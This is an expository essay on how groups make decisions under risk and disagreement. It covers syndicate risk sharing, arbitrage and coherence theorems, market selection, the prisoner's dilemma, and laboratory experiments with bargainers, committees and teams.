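Differences in caution can cause conflict even when people agree on every probability. Three oil companies might want to buy a drilling lease together before settling how to divide the costs and revenues. Pratt and Zeckhauser asked when such a group can decide whether to buy before it agrees on the shares, in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (1989). They built on the economist Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and divide the resulting money.

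If members agree on the probabilities and fix the weights on their utilities, the syndicate has a utility function for money. Its utility for any total is the largest weighted sum of the members' utilities that it can get by dividing that total among them. This function generally changes with the weights, so members who are still bargaining over their shares may disagree about which gambles to take.

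The answer is much simpler if each member has an exponential utility function,

uᵢ(x) = −e^(−x/tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the member's risk tolerance. It is roughly the largest sum for which the member would accept an equal chance of winning that sum or losing half of it, and it stays the same however rich the member is.

An efficient division must keep the ratio between any two members' marginal utilities (the value each gets from one more dollar) the same in every outcome. Otherwise, both could gain by trading a dollar in one outcome for some money in another. With exponential utilities, this means that member i receives

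xᵢ = sᵢ + (tᵢ/T) · z,

where z is the syndicate's total payoff, T is the sum of all the risk tolerances, and sᵢ is a fixed side payment. Substituting this into the member's utility function gives an expected utility of

E[−e^(−xᵢ/tᵢ)] = e^(−sᵢ/tᵢ) · E[−e^(−z/T)].

Only the last factor depends on the gamble, and it is the same for everyone. So all members rank gambles in the same way, as one person would whose risk tolerance T is the sum of theirs.

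For example, suppose Ann has a risk tolerance of $20,000 and Bob $40,000. They consider a gamble with an equal chance of winning $40,000 or losing $20,000. The table gives the certain gain or loss that would be just as good as taking the gamble:

| Who takes the gamble | Risk tolerance | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | $20,000 | −$7,110 |
| Bob alone | $40,000 | −$330 |
| Ann and Bob together | $60,000 | +$2,790 |

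Ann and Bob would each refuse the gamble alone. Together they should accept it, with Ann taking a third of any gain or loss and Bob two-thirds. Ann's share is worth $930 to her, and Bob's is worth $1,860 to him. A company that refuses the gamble may therefore be passing up a gain that its shareholders could divide among themselves. This is one reason to ask how risk-tolerant companies are in practice.

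When members agree on probabilities, the simple results hold for exponential utilities and also for utilities whose risk tolerance rises with wealth, as long as it rises at the same rate for everyone. This condition resembles Gorman's requirement that every shopper spend an extra dollar in the same way. But if members also have uncertain incomes that they don't share, the simple results generally hold only for exponential utilities.

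### Syndicates that disagree about the odds

Wilson concluded that a syndicate whose members disagree about probabilities acts like one maximiser only if they share linearly, meaning that in any given state of the world each member's part of an extra dollar doesn't depend on how much the syndicate has made. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. They showed that, for a particular set of beliefs, linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary for the group to act like one maximiser. It is necessary if the group is to do so whatever its members believe.

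Members with exponential utilities meet this stricter requirement. They divide the payoff as before and add side bets on whatever they disagree about. Ann and Bob, who give the law probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would bet about $22,000 on it at even odds if each had a risk tolerance of $20,000. Once they have settled the best side bets, all members again rank the syndicate's gambles in the same way. The syndicate's probability for each state is a geometric average of theirs, weighted by risk tolerance. If Bob has twice Ann's tolerance, the odds that the law will pass are

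9^(1/3) × (1/9)^(2/3) = 0.48 to 1,

a probability of about 0.32. The more risk-tolerant member has more influence on the group's beliefs.

Here, members' own deals produce Dietrich's kind of averaging, and nobody has to overrule a unanimous wish. Mongin's theorems don't rule this out, because the syndicate ranks only total payoffs and lets members divide each total as they like. Ann and Bob's project would reduce the total by $1,000 whatever happened, so the syndicate would refuse it, and Ann and Bob would be content with their direct bet.

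### Gambles between options that a group rejects

Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that most other syndicates will sometimes reject each of two gambles but accept a lottery between them, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. When members agree on probabilities, the exceptions are groups in which every member's risk tolerance rises with wealth at the same rate or stays constant. When members disagree about probabilities, the only exceptions are groups whose members have exponential utilities.

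Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a couple who could play tennis in the Bahamas or go shopping in Paris. Suppose each gets a utility of 3 from their preferred trip, −1 from the other's and 0 from staying at home. Each trip is unacceptable to one of them, but tossing a coin between the trips gives each an expected utility of 1, so both would rather toss than stay at home. The same can happen with money if one gamble suits Ann's attitude to risk and another suits Bob's. They can divide each gamble in favour of the person it suits, then randomise between the two to make the deal fair. David and John did something similar when they accepted a lottery between two pizza contracts, neither of which they would both have signed.

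Like the pizza lottery, such a choice breaks the independence axiom, but refusing the lottery would leave both members worse off in expectation. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that suitable gambles exist, but not that groups often face them, and they suggest that such odd choices may be rare in practice.

Conversely, a group can maximise expected utility even when its members individually do not. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually*, a forum post written in response to Wentworth's essays, considers two traders who pool their money and want to maximise the expected logarithm of the total. They follow the same rule, but chance affects each of them separately. Suppose each can keep $100 or take an equal chance of $44 or $180. The best rule is to keep the $100. Now suppose each trader also has a one-half chance of getting $1,000 instead of the result of their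 choice. The gamble becomes the better rule, because if it goes badly for one trader, the other may have $1,000 to contribute. Adding the same chance of $1,000 to both options reverses their ranking, so neither trader individually satisfies independence.

### Diamond's coin

A group may want to toss a coin even when no member can gain without another losing. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used such a case against Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a family has one concert ticket, which Ann and Bob want equally. The family considers it equally good to give the ticket to Ann or to Bob, but prefers a fair toss to either, because a toss gives both a chance.

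This preference violates the independence axiom. If giving the ticket to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, replacing one with the other on one side of the coin should make no difference. A toss between Ann and Bob should therefore be just as good as a toss that gives Bob the ticket on both sides, which is the same as giving it to him outright. Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights gives the same result, because the ticket adds the same amount to the sum whether it goes to Ann, to Bob or to the winner of a toss.

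Yet the family wastes nothing if the toss is free, because someone always gets the ticket. In the couple's choice of holiday, both people gain by tossing when the alternative is to stay at home. Here, Ann and Bob would each rather have the ticket for certain than toss for it. The family prefers tossing because it cares about fairness, which the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities from the ticket leaves out.

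The family could still lose money if it forgot that it had tossed. If it would pay $1 to toss for the ticket rather than simply give the ticket to Ann, it might pay another $1 to toss again after Ann won, and keep paying for more tosses. It can avoid this by treating a ticket Ann won in a fair toss as a different outcome from a ticket she was simply given. Its preferences can then satisfy independence, because the toss no longer mixes the same two outcomes that the family could have chosen directly. But someone who knows only that Ann has the ticket cannot tell whether the family would now pay for a toss.

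## Arbitrage theorems and groups with inconsistent members

Harsanyi, Wilson and Critch studied groups whose members are consistent decision makers, but most real groups also contain people who are not. Such a group can still avoid sure losses if it offers no arbitrage, meaning no trades with one or more members that would give an outsider a riskless profit. A group that meets this condition is jointly coherent. Nau (2025) applies this standard to individuals, games and financial markets in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*.

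### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's betting prices rule out a sure loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability. Nau and McCardle (1991) state this result in terms of gambles in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*. A gamble x pays an amount x(s) in each possible state s of the world, and a negative amount is a loss. Accepting a gamble means agreeing to any small multiple of it that an opponent chooses. Someone who accepts two gambles also accepts their sum. This assumption is reasonable only when the stakes are small, because a large bet could change a person's wealth enough to affect how they feel about the next one.

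Suppose someone accepts the gambles x₁, x₂ and so on. No combination of these gambles loses money in every state if and only if there is a probability distribution π such that

Σ π(s) · xₖ(s) ≥ 0 for every k.

For example, Dora will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a new law passes, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it fails. The first purchase avoids an expected loss only if the law has at least a 0.6 chance of passing, and the second only if it has at least a 0.6 chance of failing. Both conditions can't hold, because the two chances must add up to 1. Anyone who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

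One half of the proof is short. If every accepted gamble has a non-negative expected value under π, so does every combination of them. No such combination can lose money in every state, because its expected value would then be negative.

The other half uses geometry. Each gamble is a point, with its payoff if the law passes on the horizontal axis and its payoff if the law fails on the vertical axis. Sure losses fill the lower-left quarter of the plane. The accepted gambles and their combinations form a wedge with its tip at zero, because people who accept some gambles also accept their multiples and sums. If the wedge stays out of the lower-left quarter, a straight line through zero can separate the two. An arrow drawn from zero at right angles to this line, pointing away from the sure losses, has no negative coordinates, because the whole lower-left quarter lies on the other side of the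 line. Dividing the coordinates by their sum gives two probabilities, and these give every gamble on the wedge's side of the line a non-negative expected value. With more states, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to have a probability in mind or to buy and sell at a single price. If Ann will buy a ticket on the law at $0.45 and sell one at $0.60, but do nothing at prices in between, any probability from 0.45 to 0.60 fits her offers. Her preferences are incomplete, but she is still safe from a sure loss.

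### Why the theorem also governs asset prices

Buying a share with borrowed money is a gamble too. If the share costs P today and will be worth z(s) next year, and each borrowed dollar costs r dollars to repay, the buyer ends up with z(s) − rP. Someone who sells the share and lends out the money gets the opposite. When traders can do either at the same price, the theorem implies that there is no arbitrage if and only if some distribution π satisfies

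P = (1/r) · Σ π(s) · z(s)

for every share in the market.

Nau and McCardle apply this to a company that can buy a licence to postpone a decision. Next year it will know whether business conditions are good or bad. It can then build a plant for $112.32 that will be worth $180 in good conditions and $60 in bad ones. It would build only in good conditions, so the licence is worth either $67.68 or nothing. A share whose value depends on the same conditions costs $20 today and will be worth $36 or $12. The interest rate is 8 per cent. The share's price requires

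20 × 1.08 = 36π + 12(1 − π),

so π, the probability of good conditions, is 0.4. The licence is therefore worth 0.4 × 67.68 / 1.08 = $25.07. The company could get exactly the same payoffs by borrowing $31.33 and buying 2.82 shares, which would take $25.07 of its own money.

A manager who thinks good and bad conditions equally likely might instead discount the licence's average payoff at 20 per cent, the share's average return under those odds, and get 0.5 × 67.68 / 1.2 = $28.20. If the company paid $28 because of this calculation, it would pass up a certain gain of $2.93. But few projects have a share that matches them this closely, and without one, market prices can at best narrow down what the licence is worth.

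### Consistent members who quote different prices

Suppose Ann will buy or sell tickets on the law at $0.60 and Bob will buy or sell them at $0.40. An outsider who trades with only one of them can't guarantee a profit. But an outsider who trades with both can buy a ticket from Bob, sell it to Ann and keep $0.20 whether or not the law passes. So a group can be open to a certain loss even when each of its members is consistent.

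Nau and McCardle show that a group is free of arbitrage if and only if at least one probability distribution fits every member's offers. It isn't enough for each pair of members to share such a distribution. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and Ann, Bob and Carol will each pay $0.40 for a $1 ticket on a different candidate. Any two of them are safe from arbitrage, because two candidates can each have a 0.4 chance of winning, but an outsider who sells tickets to all three collects $1.20 and pays out only $1.

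When the sets overlap, the gap between the group's buying and selling prices can be narrower than any member's. If Ann buys at $0.45 and sells at $0.60, while Bob buys at $0.35 and sells at $0.50, an outsider can sell to Ann at $0.45 and buy from Bob at $0.50. The group's gap is then $0.05, although each member's is $0.15. Extra members tend to narrow the gap in a market because a trade needs only one willing member. In a committee with vetoes, however, each extra member can add to the pairs of options that the committee leaves unranked.

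Ann and Bob can remove the difference between $0.60 and $0.40 with a side bet, as members of a syndicate do. If both have exponential utility functions and a risk tolerance of $10,000, they will want to bet each other about $2,000 on the law at even odds. Ann then has enough staked on the law that she will pay only $0.50 for one more ticket, and Bob will sell for no less. The outsider can no longer profit, and Ann and Bob each expect to gain from the bet.

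This remedy fails for people who share their money. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes a husband and wife who hold their money jointly, assign different probabilities to the same event, and can each bet without asking the other. A bet between them would transfer no money, so they would have to agree on one price or let only one of them bet.

### An inconsistent member

No probability distribution fits Dora's offers, so none can fit the offers of any group she belongs to. A group is therefore open to arbitrage if even one member's offers are inconsistent.

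Another member can remove the arbitrage opportunity by trading with Dora before an outsider does. If Ed sells her both tickets for $1.20, he earns the $0.20 that an outsider would have taken. Once Dora has spent all she is willing to spend, only Ed's offers remain, and these may be coherent. Dora can lose her savings this way without the group losing any money, because her losses go to Ed. An outsider may therefore be unable to distinguish a market whose members exploit one another from one in which nobody makes mistakes.

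Nau and McCardle expect a small number of such people to be enough. A passage quoted in *Arbitrage and Equilibrium* explains that a trader who prefers more money to less would want to repeat a riskless profit without limit, so in principle one rational trader can rule it out. The argument assumes that Ed sees Dora's offers before outsiders do, can trade on a large enough scale and is allowed to deal with her. Even financial markets do not always meet these conditions, and a firm often falls far short of them. If its purchasing department overpays for paper, a colleague in accounts usually cannot sell it cheaper paper at a profit.

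### Becker's random consumers

Mistakes can also cancel out within a group. In 1962, the economist Gary Becker considered shoppers who choose at random among all the ways of spending their whole budget on two goods. A shopper who faces the same prices twice will usually pick two different baskets, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. The average choice of many such shoppers is much more consistent.

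Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows this with a line of algebra. Let α be the random share of income I that a shopper spends on a good with price p. The shopper buys αI/p units, and the average over many shoppers is

ᾱI/p,

where ᾱ is the average share. In Becker's case, every point on the budget line is equally likely, so ᾱ is one-half. If a crowd of shoppers have $120 each and both goods cost $1, they buy 60 units of each on average. If mushrooms rise to $2, they buy 30 mushrooms and still buy 60 peppers. A single consumer who always spent half of any budget on each good would do the same, so average demand satisfies the weak axiom. Peck finds that the choices need not be evenly spread. Any distribution of α will do, as long as it stays the same when prices change.

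In one way, a representative agent fits random shoppers better than it fits the consistent Alice and Bob, whose joint purchases of peppers and mushrooms violated the weak axiom. On average, each random shopper spends half of any extra dollar on each good, which meets Gorman's condition.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014), in *Gary Becker, RIP*, warns against reading too much into this, because demand that falls when prices rise still falls far short of efficiency. Suppose Alice prefers peppers but buys mushrooms, while Bob prefers mushrooms but buys peppers. Both would gain from a swap, but total demand does not reveal this. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts a different objection from the economist Israel Kirzner, who replied that Becker had not got rid of rationality, since his shoppers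 still take market prices as given.

Becker's result also means that well-behaved demand, though often used as evidence, cannot show that shoppers are choosing carefully, because random choice produces it too. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on individual demand that use his random consumers as an alternative to the rational model. Gode and Sunder later extended Becker's idea to sellers, using computer programs known as zero-intelligence traders.

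### Whether markets weed out mistaken members

A market might also become more coherent over time. Nau and McCardle suggest that people pick up sensible habits by adapting to the market. People with poor judgement might also lose their money, and with it their influence on prices, an idea economists call the market selection hypothesis.

The mechanism resembles Critch's agreement about the cakes, in which influence shifts towards whoever predicted better. Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening each year, independently of other years. Ann knows this, but Bob always thinks the chance is 0.4. Both have logarithmic utility functions, and they can bet on every possible sequence of events. In an efficient allocation, the ratio of Ann's spending to Bob's after t years is

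(starting ratio) × (δ_A/δ_B)ᵗ × P_A(events)/P_B(events),

where δ is a person's discount factor, the weight they give to next year compared with this year. Suppose they start out equal and are equally patient. If the event happens in 60 of the first 100 years, Ann will be spending 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 times as much as Bob.

Patience can reverse this. If Ann's discount factor is 0.90 and Bob's is 0.99, then after the same 100 years Bob spends about four times as much as Ann because he saves more, even though he is wrong about the odds every year.

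Sandroni proved in 2000 that in complete markets, where people can bet on everything that matters to them, equally patient traders survive only if their beliefs converge on the truth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every efficient allocation, where survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on how cautious people are. Other things being equal, the survivors are people who learn by Bayes' rule from initial beliefs that don't exclude the truth. Among them, survival depends on how many unknown quantities each has to estimate. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley show that the earlier conditions are necessary but not sufficient for survival.

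The hypothesis fails when markets are incomplete. Attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and Coury shows that some of the surviving beliefs never converge on the truth, however patient the people who hold them are. Incomplete markets are the more realistic case, because real people cannot insure against or bet on most of what will happen to them. Selection is also slow, and it works only through wealth, so it does not reduce the vote of a committee member who is wrong every year.

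### Three people and their hats

An outsider profited from Ann and Bob because they started with different beliefs. Bovens and Rabinowicz asked whether an outsider could also profit from people who start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and want only to increase a shared fund.

Alice and two friends each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. When the lights come on, each of them will see the others' hats but not her own. In six of the eight equally likely combinations, there are hats of both colours. So while it is still dark, all three give this outcome a probability of ¾, and any of them should be willing to pay $3 from the fund for a ticket that pays $4 if it occurs.

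Then the lights come on. At least one person must see two hats of the same colour. Her own hat is equally likely to match them or not, so her probability that the ticket pays falls to ½, and she should be willing to sell a $4 ticket for $2. A bookmaker who sold the group a ticket at $3 can now buy it back at $2. The fund loses $1 for sure, even though the bookmaker never knew more than the members did.

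Bovens and Rabinowicz first took this for a new paradox of group rationality, but then found a flaw. Suppose Alice sees two hats of the same colour and expects each friend to offer to sell only if that friend also sees two matching hats. If the hats don't all match, only Alice offers to sell, and her sale costs the fund $2. If they do all match, the sale earns $2, but her friends will offer to sell anyway. Staying silent therefore raises the fund's expected gain from zero to $1, so a plan in which everyone who sees a matching pair offers to sell is unstable.

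A plan in which all three always offer to sell is stable in a weak sense, because no one person can stop the sale. It stops making sense if there is even a small chance that both friends will fail to offer, since a member who sees two different colours knows that the ticket will win. A plan in which nobody ever sells remains stable even if members sometimes make such mistakes. The bookmaker therefore can't count on finding a seller, and the sure loss disappears. This argument protects only groups in which several people might be the one to sell, so the husband and wife with different probabilities are still exposed to a sure loss.

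Silence protects the three friends' fund from a sure loss, but they still miss a gain. If they could compare observations before replying to the bookmaker, they would know whether the hats matched and would sell only when they did. They would earn $2 a quarter of the time, or $0.50 on average.

Betting prices are an unreliable guide to belief when people act together. For example, Alice thinks a ticket has an even chance of paying out, but she is right not to sell it at even odds.

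### What the group's probabilities mean

Even a person betting alone may quote prices that differ from her beliefs. Nau and McCardle give the formula

π(s) ∝ p(s) · u′(w(s)),

where p(s) is the person's actual probability for state s, w(s) is their wealth in that state, and u′ is the value they place on one more dollar. Suppose Ann thinks a flood has an even chance of happening, has a logarithmic utility function, and would be worth $50,000 after a flood and $100,000 otherwise. A dollar is worth twice as much to her after a flood, so she will pay up to $0.67 for a $1 ticket on one. If she buys enough insurance to make her wealth equal in both cases, her price falls to $0.50, though she has learned nothing about the weather.

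The theorem recovers π, not p, so an observer who saw Ann's price fall could not tell whether she had changed her mind or covered her risk. This is also why Ann and Bob could both quote $0.50 for the law after their bet, though one was still 60 per cent sure it would pass and the other 60 per cent sure it would fail. Nau points out that the probabilities in market prices need not be anyone's beliefs, or even the average of everyone's.

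Individual attitudes to risk are just as hard to infer from a group's overall behaviour. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* describes an economy in which everyone likes risk, yet investors still earn a premium for bearing it. So a market can behave like one cautious investor with definite beliefs even if its members are not cautious and disagree with each other.

### Two prisoners who pass the test

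The largest gap between avoiding sure losses and taking certain gains appears in games, where each person's payoff depends on what the others do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Nau (2006), in *Coherent Cooperation*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate together than defect together.

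To test such a group for arbitrage, Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, treat each move as a statement of preference. If Ann cooperates, she should be willing to swap what defecting would have paid for what cooperating pays. That swap costs her $1 whether Bob cooperates (4 − 5) or defects (0 − 1). An outsider can therefore collect $1 from each person who cooperates, and loses nothing if both defect. An outcome is jointly coherent if no set of such swaps would let an outsider win money in that outcome without risking a loss in any other. Here, only mutual defection qualifies, although it pays each person $1 and mutual cooperation pays each $4.

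Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a move to each player, and nobody can gain by ignoring it if the others obey. For example, a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see boxing or ballet can toss a coin. After the toss, whoever chose the other event would go alone. The proof again uses a separating hyperplane to show that either an outsider has a winning set of swaps, or there is a distribution over outcomes under which every recommendation is worth following.

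The test does catch some failures that no single player is responsible for. In one of Nau and McCardle's games, Top is Ann's best reply to Right, Right is Bob's best reply to Bottom, Bottom is Ann's best reply to Left, and Left is Bob's best reply to Top. Each of these moves makes sense if the player expects to outguess the other. But an outsider can arrange swaps that never lose, and that win 3 from the pair whenever both choose one of these moves. This is the same problem as the two-price one, except that the players' beliefs are about each other rather than about a law.

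But the test cannot detect what Ann and Bob lose by both defecting. The swaps compare Ann's payoffs from her own moves while holding Bob's move fixed, so they leave out how Bob's choice affects her. Nau illustrates this with a second game, in which both get 0 if they cooperate, both get 2 if they defect, and both get 1 if only one defects. Defecting still adds exactly 1 to a player's payoff, so the swaps are the same as before, even though mutual defection is now the best outcome for both. An outsider who knew only the swaps could not tell whether the group was missing a gain of 3 each or had nothing to gain.

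Nau's remedy is a conditional contract. Each player submits a move in a sealed envelope, along with a yes or no to the proposal that both cooperate. If both say yes, they must cooperate. Otherwise, their sealed moves count. Ann and Bob can both say yes and name defection as their sealed move. Either would then get at most 1 by refusing, so mutual cooperation becomes jointly coherent. But neither player can bring the contract into force alone, so mutual refusal followed by defection is still jointly coherent, and the gain is available but not guaranteed.

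### When a missed gain is an arbitrage opportunity

The result is different when people trade goods for money. Suppose a mushroom is worth $2 to Alice, who owns some, and $3 to Bob. An outsider can buy one from Alice for $2.10, sell it to Bob for $2.90 and keep $0.80. The outsider can make this profit because Alice and Bob have missed a gain from trading with each other.

Nau and McCardle prove this in general. They define arbitrage in such an economy as a set of acceptable trades that leaves the members with less money in total and no more of any other good. There is no arbitrage if and only if there is a single list of prices at which each good is worth its price to anyone who owns some and no more than its price to anyone who owns none. Judged by the trades people have said they would accept, the absence of arbitrage is the same as efficiency, also called Pareto optimality.

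The theorem requires only that members like money, don't mind having more of any good, and accept mixtures of trades that they would accept separately. Their preferences needn't be complete or transitive. A market of people with inconsistent preferences can therefore meet the theorem's conditions, provided that no profitable combination of their offers remains. But the theorem's prices are based only on the trades people would accept from their present position, so they may no longer match what people would accept once wealth has shifted.

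Money helps because it lets people put a price on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob's cooperation is worth $4 to Ann and costs him $1, but the swaps give her no way to offer him anything in return. Suppose an outsider could bind both players to cooperate for a fee of $2.50 each. Both would agree, since each would keep $1.50 instead of the $1 they get when both defect. The outsider would earn $5 without risk, so mutual defection would be an arbitrage opportunity.

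Nau's *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games* treats missed gains in this way only if the gain is public knowledge and transaction costs are low. The sale of Bob's painting to Alice does not meet the first condition. Their sealed offers left an outsider no room for a profit, even though Alice valued the painting more than Bob did.

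## Laboratory experiments with bargainers, voters, teams and traders

When Alice and Bob miss a sale because neither knows what the painting is worth to the other, an observer usually can't tell that they missed a gain. An experimenter can, because the experimenter chooses the values. In a typical bargaining experiment, one student learns that a token is worth $60 to them, and another that giving it up will cost them $40. If they trade, the experimenter pays the buyer $60 minus the price and the seller the price minus $40. If they fail to agree, they forgo a combined gain of $20. The share of the available money that participants take home, called efficiency, directly measures missed gains.

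### Bargaining with and without conversation

In 1989, Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter reported eight sealed-offer experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, using the split-the-difference procedure described earlier. The procedure has many equilibria, so theory gives no single prediction. Alice might always offer 0 while Bob always asks for 1. They would never trade, but neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Or both might name 0.5 whenever that price suits them and otherwise refuse to deal. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this captures 75 per cent of the possible gains, while the straight-line bidding strategies of Chatterjee and Samuelson capture 84 per cent.

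Radner and Schotter's participants captured a large portion of the gains, and their bids broadly resembled the straight-line strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two further experiments in which each person bargained for 50 rounds. Their bids also agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. Bargainers who can't talk therefore seem to hold back roughly as the theory predicts, even with practice.

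In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers could communicate before they submitted their offers. Efficiency rose above the level of any equilibrium, especially when people spoke face to face. Many pairs agreed on one price that reflected both their values, and then both submitted it. Alice and Bob could complete some of their missed sales in the same way. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence to study how such agreements come about.

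The apparent conflict between these results and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem may come from the theorem's assumption that people lie whenever they gain from it. The theorem covers every procedure, including those that begin with a conversation. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* accounts for the experiments by assuming that a small proportion of people always reveal their true values and say they are keen to trade. The others act strategically, using the conversation to signal that they will bargain harder. On this account the extra gains depend on some people's honesty, so they may not carry over to bargainers who have lawyers or who will never see each other.

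Talking is harder to organise when each person can deal with several others. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, studied such a market in the laboratory, with deals between two or more people, and designed bargaining procedures that hide people's bids from one another. These procedures doubled efficiency compared with one that allowed no bargaining, and most of the benefit went to the players, particularly the buyers. Players still missed some gains because some of them pushed too hard for a larger share of a surplus whose size they did not know.

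### Partners who share a gamble

People can also miss gains when they are hiding nothing from each other. Under the theory of syndicates, Ann should take a third of the earlier gamble on winning $40,000 or losing $20,000, and Bob should take two-thirds, which makes it worth $2,790 to the pair. If they split it equally, Ann would refuse because her half is worth −$165 to her. Bob's half is worth $2,250 to him, so the equal split is worth about $700 less to the pair.

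John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling saw pairs in an experiment reject efficient divisions, apparently because they wanted to end up with equal amounts. They later tested this explanation in *A Simple Risk-Sharing Experiment* (2000) and found that fairness was not a significant consideration. Pairs shared badly because choosing which gamble to take distracted them from dividing it well. Joint decisions in a firm usually involve both tasks.

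### Committees that vote on a point

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point in a two-dimensional space by making proposals and voting until they settled on one. Each member's payment depended on the point chosen. Members could say which points they preferred but not how much money was at stake for them, and the rules were designed to prevent side deals.

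In some of Fiorina and Plott's experimental committees, one point, which political scientists call the core, could survive a majority vote against any other. The core predicted the outcomes better than any of the other models they tried, which came from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a committee chooses the core, its members would not all prefer any other point, because such a point would also win a majority vote.

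McKelvey's theorem implies that without a core, a series of votes could lead almost anywhere, but Fiorina and Plott's committees were much more predictable. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two of their sets of preferences and likewise found that committees without a core behaved no differently from committees with one. But each committee in Sauermann's experiment made several decisions in a row, and those with a core moved away from it as the experiment went on. In McKelvey and Ordeshook's vote-trading experiments, fewer than half of the outcomes were in the core.

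A committee that chooses a point outside the core has not necessarily missed a gain. Members who expect to meet again might take turns, or move towards a point that gives the committee more money in total. Fiorina and Plott's design could not easily detect a committee that maximises its total, since members who don't know one another's payments cannot add them up. The design also made it hard for members to be fair, because they often wrongly assumed that everyone's payments followed the same scale. When members at the edge of the space persuaded the others to move towards them, those at the edge could end up with much more money than those in the middle.

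### Steering a committee with its agenda

Charles Plott and Michael Levine became interested in agendas when their flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Members disagreed strongly, and they had one meeting to choose among a few hundred remaining fleets by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They then ran experiments with laboratory committees, and concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that whoever controls the agenda can, in some circumstances, control the decision.

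An agenda can do this even when the members' preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three members are choosing an aircraft:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-seater | Four-seater | Six-seater |
| 2 | Six-seater | Four-seater | Two-seater |
| 3 | Four-seater | Two-seater | Six-seater |

The four-seater would beat either of the others in a direct vote, but the chair first asks whether the club wants a four-seater or one of the other sizes. If members vote for whichever group includes their favourite, members 1 and 2 rule out the four-seater. The two-seater then beats the six-seater, and member 2 is left with the worst option. Had the chair started with a different question, the same members would have chosen the four-seater from the same aircraft. Because of this path dependence, an observer who saw only the result could not infer what the majority wanted.

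Member 2 could have avoided this by asking the others how they would vote in the second round. Laboratory results depend heavily on whether people can ask such questions. According to the follow-up study *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the earlier experiments clearly established the power of agendas only where the experimenter severely restricted conversation among members.

Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees vote on a known series of proposals. Some members agreed to support one another's projects, which favoured the proposals that came up early. When chairs could set the order, they chose one that benefited themselves, and members still traded votes. Other members did little to punish the chairs, and chairs were more likely than ordinary members to return a favour.

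### Groups that choose the worse gamble

A team whose members all receive the same payment does not have the conflicting interests that bargainers and voters have, so if it misses a gain, it must have made a mistake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether teams make fewer mistakes than individuals. They gave teams and individuals a choice between two gambles, one of which first-order stochastically dominated the other, meaning that it offered a better chance of a prize and was worse in no respect.

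Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw a screen with six face-down cards on the left and six on the right. A hidden coin toss, in effect, decided what the cards were:

| | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

In the main task, a student drew one card from the left, looked at it, put it back and then learned which colour would pay $0.30 on a second draw. If the first card was black and black pays, the chance of Up is 2/3. A second draw from the left then wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and a draw from the right wins with probability 6/9, so the student should switch to the right. If the first card was white and black pays, the chances of winning are 4/9 on the left and 3/9 on the right, so the student should stay on the left.

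Charness and colleagues also ran two simpler tasks. In one, they told people that the chance of Up was 2/3, so nobody had to work it out from a card. In the other, people chose between winning $2 if a nine-sided die showed 1 to 5 and winning $2 if it showed 1 to 6. The second bet never pays less. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the worse gamble.

| Task | Individuals | Pairs | Groups of three |
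|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the odds from a card | 29.4 | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| Odds given | 30.2 | 23.0 | not run |
| Die | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0 |

Groups of three did far better than individuals in the main task, but the difference between individuals and pairs could easily be due to chance. The main task had only 57 individuals, 30 pairs and 21 groups of three, and each participant or group made only one choice in the die task.

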